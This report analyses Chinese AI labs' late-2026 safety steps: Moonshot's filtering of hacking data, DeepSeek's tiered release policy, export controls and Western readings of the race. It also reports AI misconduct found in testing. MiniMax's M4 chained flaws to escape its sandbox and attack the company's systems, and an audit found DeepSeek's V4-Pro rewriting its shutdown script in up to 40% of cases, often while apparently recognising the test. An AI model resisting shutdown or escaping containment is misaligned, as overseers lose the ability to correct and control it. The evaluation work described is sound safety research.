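Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before it released the weights. It removed hacking material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

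Moonshot measured the effect by training a similar version without these precautions and testing how often each version could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version succeeded 90.5% of the time and the filtered version, which was released to the public, 81.0%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, but the public model still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it.

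The protection from the 9.5-point drop depends on which tasks the filtered model fails. The benefit could be large if these are the hardest attacks, which few people could carry out alone. If they are a random selection, an attacker can often just try again.

General programming skill probably explains why the model remained so capable. Finding a flaw requires understanding how code works, and a lab can't remove all that knowledge without ruining the product.

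Filtering still has an advantage over training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses still contains the knowledge, and someone who has downloaded the weights can undo the refusals with a little extra training. If filtering kept the knowledge out of the model, the attacker has to supply it. A skilled group could train K3.1 Pro on its own hacking examples, but a casual criminal probably could not.

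Moonshot's stated aim also leaves it a lot of freedom. The "absolute frontier" presumably includes closed American models, which are stronger than any Chinese one. Moonshot could therefore publish the best hacking model available for download and still meet that aim, as long as some closed model was better.

### MiniMax finds that its model can break in

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December, the same day that DeepSeek published its policy. Its tests of the model had produced some alarming results, which Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports in the Global Times. According to MiniMax, M4 could:

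- break modern encryption schemes that experts had reviewed and that nobody was publicly known to have broken
- find and repair many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software
- combine several flaws to escape from its sandbox (the isolated environment where a lab tests a model), gain extra privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own systems

MiniMax strengthened its own defences after the last of these findings. It also restricted some abilities in the public version of M4 and said it would provide them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, says these institutions will receive a special Cyber edition. MiniMax plans to publish the general version's weights only after internal and outside safety evaluations.

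The findings are fairly good evidence that MiniMax's caution was a response to something its staff had seen. A company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising the model's power, but MiniMax had less reason to invent an attack on its own infrastructure, since customers trust it with their data.

A filter on MiniMax's servers can block hacking requests today, but people who download the open version will be able to run it without the filter. To keep hacking abilities out of that version, MiniMax has to remove them from the weights, as Moonshot tried to do.

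MiniMax's caution seems to apply mainly to hacking. Its launch page lists recursive self-improvement ("RSI") among the tasks at which M4 leads Chinese and open models. MiniMax probably means that M4 does well on tests of AI research, not that it is already building its successor. Still, the company advertises as a strength an ability that DeepSeek's policy treats as a possible danger.

### A DeepSeek model rewrites its shutdown script

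DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, to look for dangers in the August version of V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had already released. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia published the results in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Until then, most companies that commissioned such audits had been American, according to 范's *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (2026).

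The evaluators sent the model requests through an API and studied only its answers. They tested it with and without guardrails, the safety checks a company adds around a model when it runs the service. They compared it with DeepSeek's April version of V4-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The result on shutdown resistance attracted the most attention. In such tests, a model working on a computer task receives information that a script (a short program) will turn it off. It can let the script run or edit it to stay on. V4-Pro rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

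Guardrails do not alter the model's weights, so the difference between the two figures shows how much the added protection helped, not a change in the model's own tendency to resist being switched off. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro without adding their own protection gets the version that rewrote the script in 40% of cases.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often V4-Pro would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia found that the model often showed signs of recognizing the test, and advised interpreting the result cautiously. A model might resist less because it suspects that someone is watching, or more because it treats the script as an obstacle in a puzzle that the examiners want it to solve.

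The danger also depends on what a model can do once it has avoided being turned off. V4-Pro showed only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, so a technician could presumably still have stopped it by other means. Avoiding shutdown would be much more dangerous in a model that could move to another computer.

Other results were more relevant to present misuse:

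| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target alone |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory problems |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but is not the strongest model tested |
| Manipulation | Worse at hiding its attempts than the April version |
| Deliberate attacks on its safeguards | Safety scores fall by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 |

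Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of the points lost to deliberate attacks, with the largest gain in biology. V4-Pro's capabilities were less dangerous than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas Concordia examined. But Concordia stressed that a less capable model can still be riskier to release if its safeguards are easy to defeat.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy eight days after Concordia's report. The document begins by acknowledging that advanced models may already have the potential to cause what it calls systemic consequences, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). It covers four risks:

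- **Cyberattacks**, which AI makes possible for people with less skill.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, such as help with designing or producing a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, in which AI changes what large numbers of people believe or do by persuading or deceiving them.
- **Loss of control**, which includes deception, self-replication, self-improvement, seeking power and resisting changes to a model's goals.

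The Beijing News's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) adds that loss of control includes AI that creates or improves AI models on its own. Liang told investors he hoped to build something very close to this. DeepSeek can hold both positions if it means to pursue self-improving AI and test it carefully along the way, but the staff who apply the policy will have to treat the company's main research goal as a hazard.

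#### How DeepSeek assesses a model

For each risk, DeepSeek asks whether the model can cause harm, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available protections reduce the danger to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) illustrates the difference between capability and tendency by contrasting a model that can deceive but shows no inclination to with one that deceives whenever it helps.

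DeepSeek then records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release would add to the danger. It considers both the model's own contribution and the combined effect of many releases. The combined effect matters because ten models that each make a crime slightly easier may together make it much easier.

The policy requires separate approvals for offering a model through DeepSeek's website or API and for publishing its weights. On its own service, DeepSeek can watch how people use the model, improve the guardrails or switch the model off. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, so before publishing any model's weights, it has to test the model without the guardrails on its servers.

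Even this test doesn't cover the worst case, because it removes the outer protection but leaves the refusals the model learned in training, which a determined user can also remove. For riskier models, the policy favors protections that keep working after release. Moonshot's filtered training data is an example.

#### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each model with the current strongest model that anyone can download and with the current leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. It assigns a separate tier for each of the four risks, so a model with an ordinary overall score can still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking. The table combines accounts from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

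| Tier | Level in a given risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Compare the danger with its red lines, apply strict protections, test without guardrails, consider releasing in stages and get the ethics committee's approval |
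| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a documented safety margin below its red lines and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause it, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

A red line is a level of danger that a company should not accept, whatever its rivals do. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the red lines in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under the framework, risk depends on where a model will be used, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less worrying when security researchers use it on a closed network than when a criminal uses it. *Frontier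 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an effort to apply the framework to actual models.

#### Who decides

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. DeepSeek also promises to keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases.

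This separation makes it harder for a product manager to influence a test, but everyone on the committee still works for a company that Liang controls. DeepSeek will record the safety margin for an L3 model internally, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish the full analysis. Outsiders will see DeepSeek's release decision and a summary of its reasons, but may not be able to check whether the margin was large enough. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

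DeepSeek will also have to reconcile the policy with its licence. 程 reports that the company intends its licence and terms of use to cover the harms listed in the policy, but DeepSeek's MIT licence does not forbid any kind of use. DeepSeek could add restrictions, which would limit how freely people can use the models, or accept that its terms of use bind only the customers of its own service.

### A model passes through the tiers

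Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores its danger out of 100 for each risk. The scores below are invented, because the real policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers.

| Risk | New model | Strongest open model | Frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
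| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek might approve the model for its API with guardrails that block hacking requests. It could not publish the weights yet, because the model is better at hacking than any model people can already download. Before publishing them, the staff would have to compare the danger with the red line, look for protections that still work after people download the model, and ask the committee for approval.

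If the committee hesitates and a month later a rival publishes an open model that scores 75 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model, at 72, falls below the strongest open model and drops to L1. DeepSeek can then publish it after an ordinary assessment, although its hacking ability has not changed.

The same thing can happen at the top of the scale. A DeepSeek model that scored 87 would be at L3, and the company would need to prove a safety margin before publishing it. If an American lab then released a closed model that scored 92, DeepSeek's model would drop to L2.

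#### The case for moving tiers

If criminals can already download a stronger model, DeepSeek would barely hinder them by keeping its own model closed, and it would deprive honest users of a useful tool. A fixed limit on the ability of released models would eventually block models no more capable than those already available to everyone.

Moving tiers also avoid the need to say in advance exactly how much hacking skill is too much, which nobody knows how to do. Comparing two models is much easier. The tiers can become stricter in practice when other labs are careful. For example, Moonshot's filtering kept the hacking ability of the best open models lower than it would otherwise have been, so DeepSeek's next model is more likely to count as L2.

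#### The case against them

The strongest open model sets the standard, so one careless lab can lower it for everyone. Caution does not spread as easily. Even if Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all removed hacking skills from their models, DeepSeek's standard would still fall if a fourth lab left them in.

Together, labs can also raise the limit on how capable an open model can be without any of them breaking its own rules. Moonshot says it will stay below the absolute frontier, which closed American models define. If it publishes a model just below those models, DeepSeek can publish anything weaker at L1. Open models could then keep improving as closed ones do, staying slightly behind them indefinitely.

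Red lines are supposed to prevent this, because they don't depend on what rivals have released. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis, its strictest check, only at L2 and L3. If the strongest open model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek would still count as L1 and would not need that analysis. The ordinary assessment could still stop it, since DeepSeek promises not to release any model with unacceptable risk.

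Calling a model "weaker" can also mislead, because a model that is slightly worse at hacking but much cheaper to run might help more criminals than the better one. This matters particularly for DeepSeek, which is known for low costs. Its promise to consider the combined effect of many releases could address this if staff take it seriously at L1.

#### How often will the strict rules apply?

The L3 rule may rarely matter, because it would apply only if DeepSeek caught up with the best closed models or became unusually strong in one risk area. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. By the time DeepSeek reaches the level of today's best closed models, the frontier will probably have advanced.

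V4-Pro's August version would probably have been at L1 for every risk, since Concordia found it less capable than the best open models in each risk area. DeepSeek could then have published the model without the committee's approval, even though the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases. Under the policy, whether this behavior was acceptable in a model with little ability to act on it would have had to be decided in the ordinary assessment.

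### Why did the labs act in late 2026?

Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all announced their measures within six weeks. Ma says that Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly introduced new restrictions too. So many leaders are unlikely to have changed their minds independently at the same time, so at least part of the explanation must be something that affected them all.

New capability best explains the case of MiniMax, whose model had attacked the company's own systems. It fits Moonshot fairly well, because the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro succeeded at nine out of ten hacking tasks. It explains less about DeepSeek, whose latest tested model trailed its rivals in every dangerous ability, though DeepSeek may have been preparing for a stronger model that outsiders have not yet seen.

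Regulation probably influenced all three. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot had to filter its training data before or during training, so it can't have been responding to the published draft, but it may have expected the rules. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts were already warning of a change in the rules for open models. MiniMax's decision to give the full hacking abilities only to Chinese institutions also fits the government's apparent wish to keep such tools in the country, since safety alone would not require the approved researchers to be Chinese.

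Foreign customers offer another motive, especially in Europe. DeepSeek's four risks closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for advanced general-purpose AI, though the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. "Systemic risk" is the term EU law uses. A company that wants European businesses to use its models has good reason to describe its safety work in the EU's terms. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) told French technology managers that Concordia's results raised questions for companies that run such models on their own machines.

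The policy will not remove every foreign objection. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* describes how Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had restricted DeepSeek's app because of how it handled data. Testing a model for biological risks does not address those data concerns. ChinaTechNews adds that organisations under EU rules may still have to test the downloaded weights themselves.

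American labs were also becoming more cautious in public. On 18 November OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, according to 刘. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the company delayed initial training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek is unlikely to have written a 12-page policy in three days, and it had commissioned Concordia's tests earlier. But with the leading labs discussing safety publicly, a company that wanted to be taken seriously almost had to have a policy.

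It is harder to tell whether the leaders are acting from conviction, because the labs have given up so little. Moonshot gave up some hacking ability, which few of its customers wanted, and kept the programming skill that they pay for. MiniMax is delaying the release of M4's weights, but this also makes it the only seller of M4 for some weeks. DeepSeek has only set conditions for future models, and its latest model would probably have met them easily.

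Liang controls DeepSeek, so he very probably approves of the policy. This shows he accepts some limits on what the company publishes, but not that he shares Chen's pessimism or fears the self-improving AI he hopes to build. The evidence would be much stronger if DeepSeek kept a model closed because of its own tests while a competitor published an equally dangerous one and won over DeepSeek's users.

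## How much room does the Chinese state leave these leaders?

Beijing has long controlled what chatbots may tell the Chinese public, but until October 2026 it largely let companies decide whether to publish their models' weights. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of Asia Society articles by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), reports that lab leaders in July felt no government pressure to close their models. In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and told companies to register certain exports in advance.

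### What a chatbot needs before it launches in China

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or help people organise, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements cover the popular chatbots.

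A 2024 technical standard explains how to test the model. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions about 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

The Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A lab that only uploaded weights to a foreign website would probably not have to file anything. The exemption makes little difference to the leading labs, because they also offer their models in China through apps and APIs. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's weights must follow the rules too.

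The rules also affect foreign users. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A lab that trains one model for both its Chinese app and its open release passes that discipline on to everyone who downloads the model.

Regulators have paid less attention to catastrophic dangers. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. ChinaTalk's staff disagree about how much officials know before a model is released. In the July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria says he doesn't think regulators check what a model can do in hacking or biology. Irene Zhang agrees that the written procedure omits such tests, but thinks the CAC is probably in close contact with the labs and knows roughly what their models can do.

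China has people who could run these tests. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of advanced models, but found little public evidence that it can legally demand a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so its rivals might not want to hand theirs over.

This left most decisions about dangerous abilities to the companies. Lily Ottinger, who visited several labs for ChinaTalk, thought researchers would make their models exactly as safe as the law required, because they had no computing power to spare. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek have since gone further than the content rules require.

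### Did the labs choose openness before the state praised it?

Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek were publishing model weights by the end of 2023. Interconnects argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, and that the companies had chosen openness themselves to catch up with American rivals and win users quickly. Official support followed in March 2025, when Premier Li Qiang promised more help for applications of large models and the state planning agency said it wanted to develop a system of open-source models. In July, the government approved the full text of its "AI+" plan, which sets goals for open models.

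Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to the Asia Society articles, says that China's leaders turned to open innovation earlier, after American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 showed how easily foreign technology could be cut off. Webster finds the official phrase "open source and openness" in the 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed.

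The two accounts are compatible. The Chinese government already approved of open source in general when the labs started publishing, so they had little reason to expect trouble. But it had not instructed companies to give away their most expensive products, and Liang Wenfeng could not have been following an instruction in the 2017 plan when he published R1.

Since 2025 it has been harder to separate the labs' wishes from the state's, because publishing model weights also pleases officials. But the state does not appear to require openness, since ByteDance never opened its main Doubao models and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026. The lab leaders whom Graylin met described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision.

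Officials reward AI companies for more than openness. As part of AI+, the city of Beijing aimed to have three to five advanced general models, 100 good models for particular industries and 1,000 successful applications by the end of 2025. It also encouraged large open-source models. Local governments provide offices, some computing power and, most usefully, access to city and provincial leaders. A company with a closed model can contribute to all four things that Graylin reports those leaders are judged on: jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability.

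### What Xi Jinping promised

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. He told the audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many listeners concluded that China had committed to open weights.

Webster disagrees. Openness was the first of four principles in the speech, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Near the end, Xi also called for better measures against loss of control. The Chinese government often promises development and security together, even where it knows they may conflict. Xi linked them similarly in 2014, and the 2023 rules for generative AI give them equal weight. Webster therefore thinks Beijing supports open models for now but has not decided what it will do when openness and security clash.

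Loke sees a firmer commitment. She calls the speech the culmination of years of policy and expects regulators to ban clear misuse, test the riskiest models and leave the rest open. But she says her argument does not depend on open weights, since China could also share its AI by helping other countries build and run their own systems. Her prediction is closer to Webster's than it sounds, because under both, Beijing could still stop a particular release.

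The ChinaTalk staff disagreed about whom Xi was addressing. Zakaria suspected he was warning labs that wanted to close their models. Ottinger thought he was reassuring researchers who feared a repeat of the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, lost much of his influence. Alibaba kept its next flagship model closed four months after the speech, which makes Zakaria's reading less likely.

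#### Why Beijing had not intervened

Webster considers two dangers that might turn the government against open weights. The first is that dissidents could use a downloaded model to organise against the Communist Party. He doubts that officials worry much about this. Running the best models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write.

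He takes the second danger, cyberattacks on Chinese interests, more seriously. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, made a similar point to Shen in July. He said China might decide, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Three months later, Beijing's draft export controls dealt with hacking tools directly.

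#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also used the conference to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries had founded the day before. It is based in Shanghai, and its members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Graylin thinks that China wants WAICO to compete with the United Nations' work on AI, but that WAICO's practical programme would fit well with the UN's plans.

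WAICO gives Beijing a reason to keep Chinese models available abroad. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China could not credibly lead on AI rules without models that other countries want to use, and that restricting downloads would make those models less attractive. This gives the labs only limited protection from such restrictions. A ministry in a poor country may be satisfied with a model that is cheap to run, so China could withhold its most powerful models and still offer ones that other countries want.

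### The draft export controls

In June, officials began private talks about restricting foreign access to advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The ideas ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

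The ministry's draft, published on 16 October, would add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, including 23 that concern AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

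China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The malware provision received much of the attention, but the draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence or core government work.

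How foreigners get a model matters as much as what it can do. The table is based on AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

| How foreigners get the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Weights and papers already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | Simplified licensing |
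| Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Simplified licensing |
| Other foreign deployment of a model with restricted technology | Controlled |

The exemption for public technology cannot cover a model's first release, because the model is not public until the lab publishes it. The government can stop the weights from leaving the country before that release, but the controls no longer apply once the weights are online.

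A general model that writes excellent code can also find flaws in software, which is a restricted technology, and write malware, which is a prohibited one. If officials apply the prohibition only to specialised hacking tools, a lab can probably publish such a model with a simplified licence. If they apply it to any model that can produce working malware, the lab may have to remove that ability or keep the weights in China. Much depends on the thresholds in the final text, on which the ministry invited comments.

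The draft also gives labs a reason to prefer closed models, because it exempts API access. A company could offer foreigners the same coding model through its paid API without an export licence. Alibaba's decision to offer Qwen4-Max only through its own service would fit this incentive, but it had usually kept its best models closed before the draft.

#### What is already in force

From 16 October until a revised list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, according to the ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026). This requirement began before public consultation ended on 15 November. It covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its owner to a foreigner. The company states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

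DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. Both then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and cited in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some that it had not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). The founder of a Chinese AI start-up told 财联社 that smaller companies used to have to guess what was allowed, so they often held back from foreign business.

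The same CCTV-linked account said companies could continue selling "as usual", according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. State media had an interest in calming foreign customers, so the releases are better evidence. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation. But registering is much easier than obtaining a licence, and officials have not yet shown how they would treat a model they consider dangerous.

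In the summer, Graylin offered three explanations for why the labs felt no pressure while the press reported plans for restrictions. The labs might not have been told, the government might have been divided, or the restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft fits the last best.

### Is DeepSeek partly state-owned?

Graylin calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned" and says its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will guarantee its success. Liang told investors in May that the government would not give him a single cent. Press reports and the company register support parts of both statements.

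The national AI fund supplied about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round of 2026, which probably bought less than 1% of the company. In the second round, state-linked investors such as the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom shared a 17.3% stake with private firms. Tencent and CATL paid for about a fifth of that stake, so the other 29 investors, several of them private, hold about 14% of DeepSeek.

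The state therefore owns a small part of DeepSeek and cannot use its shares to overrule Liang, who controls the votes. Graylin wrote before the second round, when the state's share was even smaller.

Irene Zhang argued in July that Liang had not fully accepted the role of national champion, because he took little money from state funds, though many would gladly have invested. Her argument is weaker now that he has let two state telecoms companies invest, although they did so on the same terms as everyone else.

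#### Power without shares

The government has stronger means of influencing a lab than owning part of it. Triolo expects officials to work with Huawei, other chip designers and the chipmaker SMIC to decide who gets China's advanced chip-making capacity. A lab that depends on Huawei chips has good reason to stay on friendly terms with those officials. DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai, which requires regulators' approval, and Graylin says Beijing is reluctant to let leading companies list abroad.

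Central and local governments have been asking start-ups for shares. Graylin reports that companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers and governments may distrust a firm partly owned by the Chinese state. Leaders who refuse may lose some help in China in exchange for more freedom abroad.

Zhipu has been closer to the state than most Chinese AI labs. State funds were among its early backers, and ChinaTalk describes it as the leader in installing models on customers' own machines, with some government work. Public bodies have probably become less important to Zhipu since its API overtook those installations as its main source of revenue.

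Other labs are moving the same way. Graylin found that Chinese customers pay little for text models and that growth now comes from abroad. As foreign sales grow, the government loses some of its influence as a customer, but its power to approve or block exports matters more.

### Three ways Beijing could handle a dangerous model

In July, three ChinaTalk writers each described how China might handle its first model that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. One scenario is named after Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

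| Scenario | What happens to the model | What would signal it |
|---|---|---|
| Let It Rip | The lab publishes it like any other | Weights appear within days of launch, with no outside testing |
| China's Glasswing | Chosen Chinese organisations use it first, and the public gets a weaker version later | Officials call for testing before release, and labs delay their weights |
| Black Box | The state takes the full model for its own use and partly nationalises the lab | A lab alerts officials, who then block its planned release |

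Zakaria wrote the first scenario and considered it the status quo, because he saw no system that would catch such a model in time. Ottinger thought the second was fairly likely but would cause fights. Chinese technology companies compete fiercely, and nearly all of them build models, so a lab would have to share its best work with direct rivals. She also feared endless testing, with each week of delay costing the lab money, because no official would want to take responsibility for the final release.

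Zhang defended the third scenario, which three of her colleagues gave a 15% chance. She argued that China has enough good labs that the government could take over one and let the others keep publishing. Zakaria objected that officials would first have to learn that the model was exceptional, and then reverse everything they had been saying about openness. ChinaTalk also asked some AI models for estimates and got 30% from DeepSeek's model and 45% from Kimi, but neither estimate is based on inside knowledge of government plans.

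MiniMax's release of M4 in December looks most like the second scenario, because only approved Chinese institutions will get the model's full hacking abilities. Zakaria had predicted that a smaller lab would be more willing to do this than Alibaba. MiniMax also chose research institutions instead of competitors, which avoided the problem that worried Ottinger. But the company announced the arrangement itself, and it is not clear whether officials asked for it.

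A serious attack could make the government much stricter. Ottinger's example was a hacker shutting down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a country such as Pakistan. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast, suggested that a leak of embarrassing state secrets might have the same effect.

American progress could push Beijing in the other direction. Ottinger thought that if people could already use stronger American models without disaster, Chinese officials would see less harm in releasing Chinese ones. The American lead has grown since, so officials may now find this argument more appealing. But those American models are closed, so their record is weak evidence that open weights would be safe.

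## How have Western analysts read these leaders, and how well have the readings held up?

Western analysts explain Chinese AI in four main ways. Some think China is racing America to AGI. Others think Beijing wants useful AI in factories and offices and has little interest in AGI. A third group treats open models as industrial strategy. A fourth studies the founders and sees them as believers with their own agenda. These explanations lead to different expectations, and enough has happened since early 2025 to check many of them.

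### A race to AGI

In a March 2025 letter to the White House science office about American AI policy, OpenAI described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030", a phrase that ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes. The date probably comes from China's 2017 national AI plan, which appeared five years before ChatGPT and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already popularised the idea of a race in 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that treats superintelligence as a contest the democracies have to win.

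Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more careful case in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. His argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* has four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, but labs spend the savings on better models.
2. AI that is smarter than almost everyone at almost everything will need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
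3. Several American companies will have the chips. China will have them only if export controls fail.
4. If China gets them, it might take the lead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If it doesn't, America and its allies will be alone in having such AI, and might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last.

The first step also explains why R1 alarmed Amodei less than it alarmed investors. Suppose an American model had cost $40 million to train a year earlier. At the usual rate of progress, an equally good model would now cost $10 million. Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, was worse by about a factor of two, so the expected cost falls to $5 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, so its efficiency was about normal for the date.

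Amodei's argument does not depend on what Chinese lab leaders want. He wrote that DeepSeek's staff seemed like curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology, but that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". Because he had already granted the point about their motives, quoting Liang Wenfeng's interviews to show that he is not a nationalist does not answer the argument.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin questions a different premise, that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. He warns that a strategy built on this belief could do more harm than the threat itself. Amodei could reply that he called a lasting lead only a possibility, and that a small chance of Chinese military dominance is reason enough for caution. The disagreement depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Even a short lead could grow if the effect is strong,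 but if it is weak, rivals will keep catching up, as Chinese labs did in 2025.

#### How the forecasts have done

Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were a third to a half of what a major American company had, and he correctly expected the gap to grow greatly. In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips, a tenth of what xAI had used the year before.

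Amodei was wrong, or at least early, about reasoning models. He thought R1 had appeared at an unusual moment when several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Nearly two years later, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all sell them. The time gap between Chinese and American models hardly changed for more than a year either. Amodei put V3 level with American models seven to ten months older, and in April 2026 the American government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind. America's lead has grown since October, so the change he expected may have begun late.

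In a paper on where the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic attributes the delay to smuggled or rented chips and distillation, which it says allowed Chinese labs to stay close. If so, Amodei's forecast failed because nobody enforced the controls as he had assumed. This is possible, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because any Chinese success can count as a failure of enforcement.

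Neither of the two worlds Amodei described fits 2026 well. China has more than a million AI chips, but they are weaker than Nvidia's, and many companies share them. As a result, China has several good labs, but none can train a model as large as America's largest. Amodei's forecast for very powerful AI runs to the end of 2027, so one of his two worlds could still arrive.

#### Amodei in late 2026

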